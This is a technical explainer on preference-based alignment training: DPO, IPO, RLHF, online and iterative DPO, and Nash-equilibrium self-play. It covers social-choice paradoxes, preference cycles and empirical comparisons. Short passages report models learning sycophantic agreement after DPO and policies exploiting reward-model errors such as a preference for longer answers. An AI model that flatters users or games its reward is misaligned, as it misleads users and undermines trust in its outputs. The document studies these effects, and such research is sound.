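Each person in this example has consistent preferences, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the group's combined preferences. Everyone prefers B to C and most people prefer A to B, so under the model practically everyone would have to prefer A to C, but only 60% do. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the problem doesn't depend on strict rankings. Even if each type of person follows a Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent the mixture.

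A is the majority winner, or Condorcet winner, because it beats every other answer in a head-to-head vote. An answer's average win rate, or Borda count, is the chance that a random person prefers it to a rival drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. B has the highest average win rate because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

### Why both methods choose B

For IPO, this follows from the objective, which uses each answer's average win rate as its reward. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that makes the three answers equally likely, the optimal policy gives B 65% of the probability, A 33% and C 2%.

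DPO's loss doesn't mention average win rates, but it ranks answers by them too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for pairs drawn uniformly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for any distribution, provided it supplies the two answers in a pair independently. At the minimum of the loss, changing one answer's score r(y) must not help, and this requires

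average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y beats z)

where both averages run over rivals z from the data's distribution. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is the actual one. The left side rises with r(y) in the same way for every answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

In the example, DPO's best fit puts B's score 0.31 above A's, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. At β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy makes B about 21 times as likely as A, compared with about twice as likely under IPO. Because both methods rank the answers in the same order, with equal sampling both should pick the all-round winner in the earlier four-answer example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

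The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite minimum and a policy that can give each answer its own score. The ranking applies to implicit rewards, so the policy can still give another answer the highest probability if the reference model is biased towards it.

Collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority verdict, a common way of cleaning the data, changes the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. This puts A first, but because every preference now appears certain, DPO's optimum gives A all the probability at any β.

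### The winner depends on who wrote the candidates

Suppose A and B are equally common in the data and C makes up a share c. B's average win rate minus A's is then 0.5c − 0.1. Under both methods, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A comes first if it makes up less. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of answers that people compared, even when their preferences stay the same. Unlike the earlier dependence on pair counts under misspecification, this dependence remains even if the policy can represent any distribution.

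Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose people don't care about wording, and the candidates are three wordings of A, three of B and one of C. C then makes up one in seven candidates, and A wins. With one wording of each, B wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the result depends on how similarity is measured.

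Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in opinion surveys. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. They treated the options as competing answers and estimated scores for them among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the third option had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to other options changed which one came first. The groups' disagreements are real, but the scores are estimates from a choice model, and survey options are very different from chatbot answers.

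*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences with a majority winner that IPO fails to put first. But for any preferences with a majority winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO put it first. Sampling the winner almost all the time works, because the winner then scores about 50% against the samples and every other answer scores less. To use this directly, a developer would have to know or estimate the winner.

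IPO ranks answers correctly under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, although the distribution still affects the size of the gaps between answers. Strong transitivity means that the answers can be ordered so that, if A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley-Terry preferences always have this property.

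### Is average win rate a good target?

Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. Average win rate depends on the size of each win, whereas a majority vote treats 51% and 100% alike. Average win rate therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them.

Whether that makes people better off depends on how strongly they prefer one option to another, which comparisons don't record. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The average value is then 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Now suppose the 60% value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 40% at 0.8, 1 and 0.9. The averages become 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. Each group ranks the options the same way in both cases, so no voting rule that uses only these rankings can pick the option with the highest average value both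 times.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how costly this missing information can be. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that the person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b · (value of y − value of y′)), where a larger b means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best average value any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

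(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

when there are many answers, even with unlimited data. At b = 5 this is about 2.5. Without a KL penalty, choosing the answer with the highest average win rate has a distortion of at most the square of this, about 6.4, and for large b it can be as high as roughly b. Training towards a Nash equilibrium achieves the best possible guarantee.

The results for RLHF and DPO are much worse when the policy must stay near a reference model, because distortion can then grow exponentially with b. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which answer C is very common in the data, but the reference model almost never gives it. The policy must in practice choose between A and B, yet nearly all the evidence about them comes from comparisons with C. A tiny minority loves B, while the majority likes C best and slightly prefers A to B. B can then beat C slightly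 more often than A does, so B gets the higher score even though A is worth far more on average.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to this mismatch between the data and the reference model. If the reference model wrote the compared answers, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a strong defence of average win rate when that condition holds, but developers break it when they reuse public datasets. The analysis also clips the learned rewards, which standard DPO doesn't do.

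Even without a mismatch, the compromise answer can be one that hardly anyone wants much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers, who value summaries as follows:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If each group chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the other two, so DPO ranks it first. At β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, DPO makes it about 14% more likely than either of them. A policy that maximised average value with the same penalty would make it 1/28 as likely as either. DPO favours the medium summary only slightly, and it loses more by not accounting for how strongly the first two groups feel.

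Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to students who need the grant. Majority rule and average win rate always agree when there are only two answers, so the example doesn't support choosing majority rule over average win rate.

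Average win rate also rewards raters for lying. In the 60-40 example with equal sampling, B wins if everyone is truthful. But if more than a third of the majority group falsely rank C above B, B's average falls below A's, and A, the majority's favourite, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from known results in voting theory that apply to most voting rules.

With more information from each rater, training could aim at other targets. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that preferences among three responses are needed when differences between raters are unobserved. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO approximately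 by linking each comparison to another from the same person. They also found a loss that, given labels from every type of rater, leads to the policy with the best average value, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such direct loss can use the remaining pairs. A developer who wants to learn from those pairs has to train separate reward models, which loses DPO's simplicity.

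### How common are cycles?

In the 60-40 example, the majority votes rank A first, B second and C third, but pooled preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so no answer is a majority winner.

With equal sampling, every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so DPO and IPO both leave the reference model unchanged. Changing only how often each answer is sampled can break this tie. If half the sampled answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, B has the highest average win rate, 54%, because it beats C, the answer sampled most often.

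Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a set of scores can agree with every majority vote if and only if those votes form no cycle. Training may not find such scores even when they exist. They exist in the 60-40 example, but DPO's fitted scores still put B above A.

They also prove that when at least three raters rank answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty very quickly as the number of answers grows. The rankings need not all be equally likely. When they are equally likely, three raters ranking three answers produce a cycle only about 6% of the time. But 20 answers contain 1,140 sets of three, so it would be surprising if none of them formed a cycle.

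*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had an AI judge called JEV compare 80 texts in every possible pairing. Of the 82,160 sets of three, 639 (0.8%) formed a cycle, whereas coin flips would give 25%. But strong transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry model requires in every ordered triple, held in only 80% of those the study checked. This judge's preferences therefore violated the model much more often than they formed cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found inconsistent verdicts when AI judges compared the outputs of three models, which matters because AI judges label many preference datasets.

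Neither result shows how often people's preferences form cycles. A single judge whose preferences form a cycle is inconsistent, but a population's preferences can form one even if every member is consistent. Ordinary preference data can't settle the question either, because with one label per pair, three equally good answers would appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance.

### When the model's answers feed the next round

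Developers often repeat preference training, using the latest model to write the next set of candidate answers. The policy then changes the sampling distribution, which changes the next policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this loop for IPO. In each round, a share λ of the candidates comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model can also move, in proportion to

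(current policy)^α · (original reference model)^(1 − α)

so it stays fixed at α = 0, and at α = 1 each new policy becomes the next reference model. With unlimited labels, the next policy is IPO's optimum for this reference model and the current candidates.

In the 60-40 example, using a fixed reference model and fully on-policy data (λ = 1) moves IPO from the compromise, B, to the majority winner, A, after one round, although the loss and the raters stay the same. At β = 0.1, the first policy gives B 65% and C only 2%. C's share of the next candidates is therefore well below a fifth, and the second policy gives A 70% and B 29%. Later rounds settle at about 64% for A.

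Updating the reference model each round can make a policy choose an answer almost every time, even if only a modest majority prefers it. Suppose there are two answers, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference model that starts at 50-50, the policy chooses A 73% of the time after every round. If each policy becomes the next reference model, every round adds 1 to A's log-odds, and after ten rounds the policy chooses A more than 99.99% of the time. The paper proves that for strongly transitive preferences, apart from exact ties, the policy collapses onto the top answer at α = 1. For α below 1, the policy doesn't collapse completely, but it gets closer as λ/(β(1 − α)) increases.

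Cycles cause a different problem. When the policy leans towards C, B does well because it beats C. The next policy leans towards B, which helps A, and a policy that leans towards A helps C again. If each answer beats the next with probability ½ + a and the original reference model and the fixed source are uniform, the policy keeps oscillating when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

In the example with three equal groups, a is 1/6. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the left side is 0.93 for a fixed reference model, so small deviations die out slowly. At α = 0.5 the left side is 1.18 and the policy oscillates. Taking half the candidates from the fixed source lowers it to 0.48 and restores stability. At α = 1, any amount of on-policy data makes the policy oscillate.

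To test this, the paper simulated the updates on tables of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia. On the 118 tables with cycles, oscillations grew with α and λ/β, and on the 4,924 strongly transitive tables, policies became more concentrated. These counts don't measure how common cycles are, because the paper compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, so one pair might be compared on helpfulness and another on correctness. The simulations also updated exact probabilities instead of training a language model. A parallel analysis of DPO found the same two kinds of behaviour.

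## How much does training on the model's own fresh answers repair?

Several of the failures described so far arise because the pairs stay the same while the model changes. An obvious remedy is to keep generating new pairs of answers with the current model. RLHF already trains on fresh answers, but it also uses a different loss, usually PPO's, and gets its labels from a separate reward model instead of directly from raters. When RLHF beats offline DPO, any of these three differences could be the reason.

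Experiments can only partly separate the effect of fresh answers from the effects of the labeller and the loss. Raters can't label answers as fast as training produces them, so fresh answers need a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks solutions. But a developer can also use such a labeller on old answers, and can train on fresh answers with DPO's loss.

### Online and iterative DPO

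Online DPO repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes two or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller scores or compares them.
3. The training code forms pairs from the results.
4. One gradient step on the DPO loss updates the model, which then writes the next batch.

The code treats the sampled answers as ordinary data, so the gradient passes through the loss but not through the sampling.

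Iterative DPO works in longer rounds. In the version described in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the model trains on a whole dataset in each round, then becomes the next reference model and generates a new dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places all the variants on one scale by s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Online DPO has s = 1, offline DPO never refreshes that model, and semi-online DPO lies in between.

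Developers form the pairs in different ways. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues sampled two answers and had a preference model estimate the probability p that the first was better. Their loss counts the pair in both orders, with weights p and 1 − p. For general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the answer that a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped the prompt if the answers were all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight answers, all eight will be wrong 43% of the time, so hard problems often provide no training signal.

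### Explanations that failed in 2024

The most thorough early comparison is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. It trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel the answer pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online runs first trained a second preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label answers that the policy wrote during training. Both used the IPO loss but differed in the answers and the labeller.

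At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The online runs did this with a single setting, while the offline results came from a search over β, learning rate and training length.

The study then tested five possible explanations. The first was that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this, the study saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. In their original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but more shuffling lowered performance considerably. The pairs seem to help most when the model trains on them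 while it still writes similar answers.

Training offline on better answers didn't close the gap either. In the study, pairs generated by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Accuracy at ranking pairs also didn't explain the results. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies about half or fewer, yet the online policies wrote better answers.

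Another test replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on most datasets, but training on the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as online training. This suggests that old pairs do the most harm when the loss also lowers the probability of an answer, which fits the earlier evidence on squeezing. In the last test, which used policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly with size.

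### DPO against PPO

Two other studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO, which changes the loss as well. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* also included iterative DPO, which helps to show how much of the difference comes from the answers. On a safety dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it obtained these results:

| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
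| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

New answers with reward-model labels brought DPO's safety up to PPO's level in two rounds, but its answers remained much less helpful.

Iterative DPO also failed at programming, where test cases supplied nearly perfect labels. Given five attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of introductory problems from the APPS benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. On the harder CodeContest problems, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2%, offline DPO none, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%.

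These results don't isolate the effect of the loss. When the model found no correct program for an APPS problem, the pair used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so some chosen answers weren't the model's own. PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With small batches and without two other refinements, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from.

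*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference. It compared DPO and PPO by training Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, with each method on each of five datasets and averaging the scores over 11 benchmarks. PPO led on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from one dataset of chatbot comparisons, on which DPO badly damaged safety. On the other four together, the two methods were about level in safety.

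The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of fresh answers. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their offline DPO runs used answers from this same model, labelled by the same reward model or answer checker as in the online runs. The DPO runs therefore differed mainly in how often the model generating the answers was updated.

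They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Unlike PPO, it needs no value function.

The two columns on the right give results with GPT-4o as judge:

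| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

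Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500, but only a quarter on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing the model every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step, which agrees with the earlier finding that light shuffling does no harm. For general instructions, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable with the settings used.

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, so most of the gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning in this experiment came from training on stale answers rather than from DPO's loss. The mathematics results also show that DPO with right-or-wrong labels doesn't always fail as it did on programming in 2024. The studies used different models, tasks and refresh schedules, so they don't show which of these explains the different results.

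The choice of loss can still matter when the model trains on its own fresh answers. Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of IPO and DPO on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy, each at its best β. With PaLM 2 as the judge, IPO's summaries beat DPO's 60.8% of the time. The two methods behaved very similarly at small β, as they do offline.

Online training also caused problems. In mathematics, the models' next-token probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens, and adding a loss term to prevent this didn't work reliably. In runs that kept the reference model fixed, answers sometimes became very short and accuracy fell. On general instructions, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. Online DPO on those instructions alone also cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on both kinds of task together gave a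 score of 57.3%.

### Why can a reward model trained on the same pairs help?

It is odd that a reward model helps, because it learns from the same pairs as offline DPO, so its labels for new answers can't contain any new information about what raters want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, the policy class contains the optimum and both stages optimise perfectly.

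They then tested this on summarisation with Pythia models. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same preference pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The model trained on its own answers did better than the offline one, with the same loss, settings and number of steps. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO on the same data.

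Swamy and colleagues found evidence against several explanations for the gap. Both runs used the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a difference in regularisation couldn't explain it. Nearly tripling the data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, so the extra samples didn't seem to make optimisation easier. Training on fresh answers also still helped when all the original pairs came from the fine-tuned model.

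Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. To judge a route through a maze, a reward model only has to learn to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction. If simple reward functions take less data to learn, RLHF can first learn one and then search only among the policies that are best for it, while offline DPO has to search among all policies.

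Several results fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than models that had to express the reward as a sum over tokens, and DPO's implicit reward did worse still. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many new answers. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked answers about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is a simple task. Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model also fits this account.

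But the supporting theorem assumes that the model can represent the best policy for the simple reward and that reinforcement learning finds it. It doesn't prove that neural networks learn simple rewards first. The evidence for that is indirect and comes from one task. The advantage should also disappear when judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

The explanation also covers only part of the benefit. This study's "online" runs appear to draw their answers in one batch from the model at the start of the round, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. In their mathematics experiment, refreshing the answers helped even though a fixed program checked them, so there was no reward to learn.

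A theorem by Kim and colleagues suggests why fresh answers help. When answers don't share parameters, a DPO step changes an answer's implicit reward in proportion to the gap between its actual win rate and the one the policy predicts, multiplied by how often the answer appears in the data. If the model now gives a bad answer half the time, but that answer makes up only 0.1% of the old data, the correction is about 500 times larger with fresh answers than with the old data.

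### What fresh answers fix, failure by failure

Training on fresh answers helps most with outputs that the original data never covered. If the policy starts to give answer C half the time, three quarters of randomly sampled pairs will include C, and the labeller's verdict on it will enter the loss. This addresses the weakness behind the coverage theorems, provided that the labeller judges C correctly. Training on fresh answers doesn't help with good answers that the model hardly ever writes. If the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of writing an answer, 25 samples will include it only 0.25% of the time.

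Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment showed that sampling the pairs from the model once, before training, isn't enough to prevent likelihood displacement. Repeated sampling should do better, because a model that began to comply with unsafe requests would produce compliant answers for the judge to reject. But two similar refusals can still lower each other's probability in every round. The experiments are mildly encouraging. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online mathematics runs, chosen answers lost little probability, and adding a fine-tuning loss brought no benefit. In the 2024 study of the online-offline gap, the original dataset's chosen answers became less likely under both online and offline training, though the fall was largest offline.

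Training on fresh answers doesn't by itself fix the problem of labels that look certain, because each new pair still gets only one label. The weighted loss that Calandriello and colleagues used does address this, because a preference of 80% gives DPO a finite target. This benefit comes from the labeller's probabilities and would be just as large with old answers. Updating the reference model every round further weakens the penalty, because β then limits only the distance from the previous round's model.

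Online training does not prevent over-optimisation either. In the gap study, online policies also improved and then declined as they moved away from the starting model, and the preference model became less accurate on their answers. Online training replaces errors about answers outside the data with errors in the labeller's judgement, which the policy has many chances to find.

A model can reach a low loss and still rank the worse answer higher. Fresh sampling helps with this because the model's most frequent mistakes appear most often in the new pairs. But if the reference model stays fixed, the KL penalty can still require the wrong ranking. Fresh pairs also don't expand the set of rewards a policy can express, so RLHF still did better in Shi and colleagues' tests when only the policy had this limitation.

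Disagreement between raters is a different kind of problem. New candidate answers change which answer has the highest average win rate, and can make training oscillate when preferences are cyclic. Online IPO is a form of self-play, so it has a different target from offline IPO.

### Where offline DPO remains in use

Open training pipelines still use offline DPO, usually as a middle stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) tests both DPO and PPO, and its preference data combine answers from its own models and other models. The full pipeline runs supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of open models, also places preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

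Olmo 3's pairs are far from on-policy. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of them match an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged the answers in another 125,000. In the study, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO. It stayed high after reinforcement learning, so later training on fresh answers doesn't necessarily undo the effects of offline pairs. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the pairs from the two Qwen models.

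This stage takes little compute. *WildTrace* (2026) reran it for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with one epoch on eight GPUs. It set β to 5, compared with 0.1 in the original DPO experiments, probably because this version averages log-probabilities over tokens.

The savings are larger for agents that search the web, because each fresh attempt requires many calls to paid services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured about $350 in search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent entirely offline. After fine-tuning on 33,000 recorded searches, the agent made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and the researchers used DPO to train the agent on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts.

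| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained with online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, but by no more than four points, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning. The comparison with WebExplorer doesn't isolate the effect of online training because the agents learned from different data. Among larger agents, the best online results were well ahead of the offline ones. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.3 to 44.1.

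Besides costing less, offline pairs can contain answers that the model wouldn't yet write itself, such as those from a stronger model or a human expert. Zhao and colleagues say that pipelines combine stages partly because external examples make useful behaviour easier for the model to reach, and training on the model's own answers then corrects the mistakes it makes. Offline training is also easier to reproduce, since every run uses the same pairs, and it works when expert comparisons are available but a trustworthy automatic judge isn't.

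When a good judge exists, semi-online DPO offers much of the same convenience. The model can generate all the answers for the next block of updates in parallel, and each update needs only two answers per prompt, while GRPO needs a whole group.

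## How do the game-theoretic and self-play methods work?

IPO maximises a policy's win rate against a fixed sampler μ, minus the KL penalty. Its optimum is the best reply to μ under that penalty, but a best reply to one opponent can lose to another. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. IPO favours B if μ samples all three equally, although most people prefer A to B. The game-theoretic methods replace μ with the policy being trained, so the opponent changes as the policy changes.

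### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe training as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, and both policies answer the same prompts. A player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers its policy's answer. The two payoffs always add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

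π* = the policy π with the highest value of min P(π beats π′), where the minimum runs over all rivals π′

Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that some policy guarantees 50%. Voting theorists have studied such a policy since the 1960s and call it the minimax winner.

In rock-paper-scissors preferences, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, and every rival then wins exactly half its comparisons. Any other mixture loses to some rival more than half the time. For example, if a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, a rival that always gives C wins 62.5% of the time.

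If one answer is preferred to every other in 60% of comparisons, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, because any other answer would win only 40% of comparisons against it. More generally, the equilibrium policy always gives the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, and mixes several answers if there is no such answer.

Munos and colleagues use an example to argue that the equilibrium is a better target than a reward. Suppose one group of people prefers B to A, another prefers A to C and a third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other comparisons. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy chooses A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. If they make up 36%, 32% and 32%, it chooses A 32% of the time, B 32% and C 36%. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equally sampled pairs ranks A first in the first population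 and B first in the second, so a policy that maximises it switches from always choosing A to always choosing B. The comparison leaves out RLHF's KL penalty, which would soften the switch because the fitted rewards are almost equal.

### Adding the KL penalty

Most of the methods solve a version of the game with a pull towards the reference model. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

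The last term is there so that the payoffs still add up to one. It doesn't affect the first player's choice. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π*)/β)

This is the formula for IPO's optimum with π* in place of μ. The equilibrium policy is its own best reply.

Suppose the answers that the winner beats 60-40 tie with one another. The winner's average win rate is then 0.1 higher than theirs against any policy, so its log-ratio exceeds each of theirs by 0.1/β. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the winner a probability of 73% when there are two answers but only 23% when there are ten. At β = 0.01, the winner gets more than 99.9% in both cases.

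The reference model can also shift the equilibrium of a preference cycle in unexpected ways. In strict rock-paper-scissors, suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 50% and B and C 25% each. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 35%, B 28% and C 37%. C has the highest probability because it beats A, the answer that the penalty favours.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee. No rival policy can score above 50% after the penalties are included, but one may still win more than half of the comparisons. For the population with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A, the penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives A about 64% of the time, as repeated on-policy IPO did in the earlier example. A policy that always gives A beats this equilibrium in 54% of comparisons, but has a larger KL penalty.

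### One policy that plays itself

A developer could look for the equilibrium by training two models against each other, but this doubles the memory needed, and adversarial training is known to be unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one model is enough. The game treats both players alike, so two players that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule remain identical.

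Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several answers from the current policy and has a judge compare them in pairs. The judge can be a person, a prompted language model or a trained preference model. Each answer's reward is its share of wins, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of answers with high rewards. For language models, the exact version of the update is

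π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

where π_t is the policy after t rounds and η is the step size. Researchers call this rule the multiplicative weights update.

If the policy in strict rock-paper-scissors starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, the win rates against it are 50% for A, 37.5% for B and 62.5% for C. With η = 1, the next policy is 49.8% A, 22.0% B and 28.2% C. C has gained, as it should, but the policy is now further from the equilibrium, and the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π) has risen from 0.057 to 0.061. In this game the exact update can never reduce that divergence, whatever the value of η, and the policy circles the equilibrium while drifting outwards.

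However, the average of all the policies does approach the equilibrium. SPO's theorem relies on a standard property of such updates called no regret, which means that over many rounds the policies do almost as well on average as the best single policy would have done against the same opponents. After T rounds, the best rival's advantage over the average policy is at most proportional to 1/√T. If one policy clearly beats all others, the bound shrinks to about 1/T.

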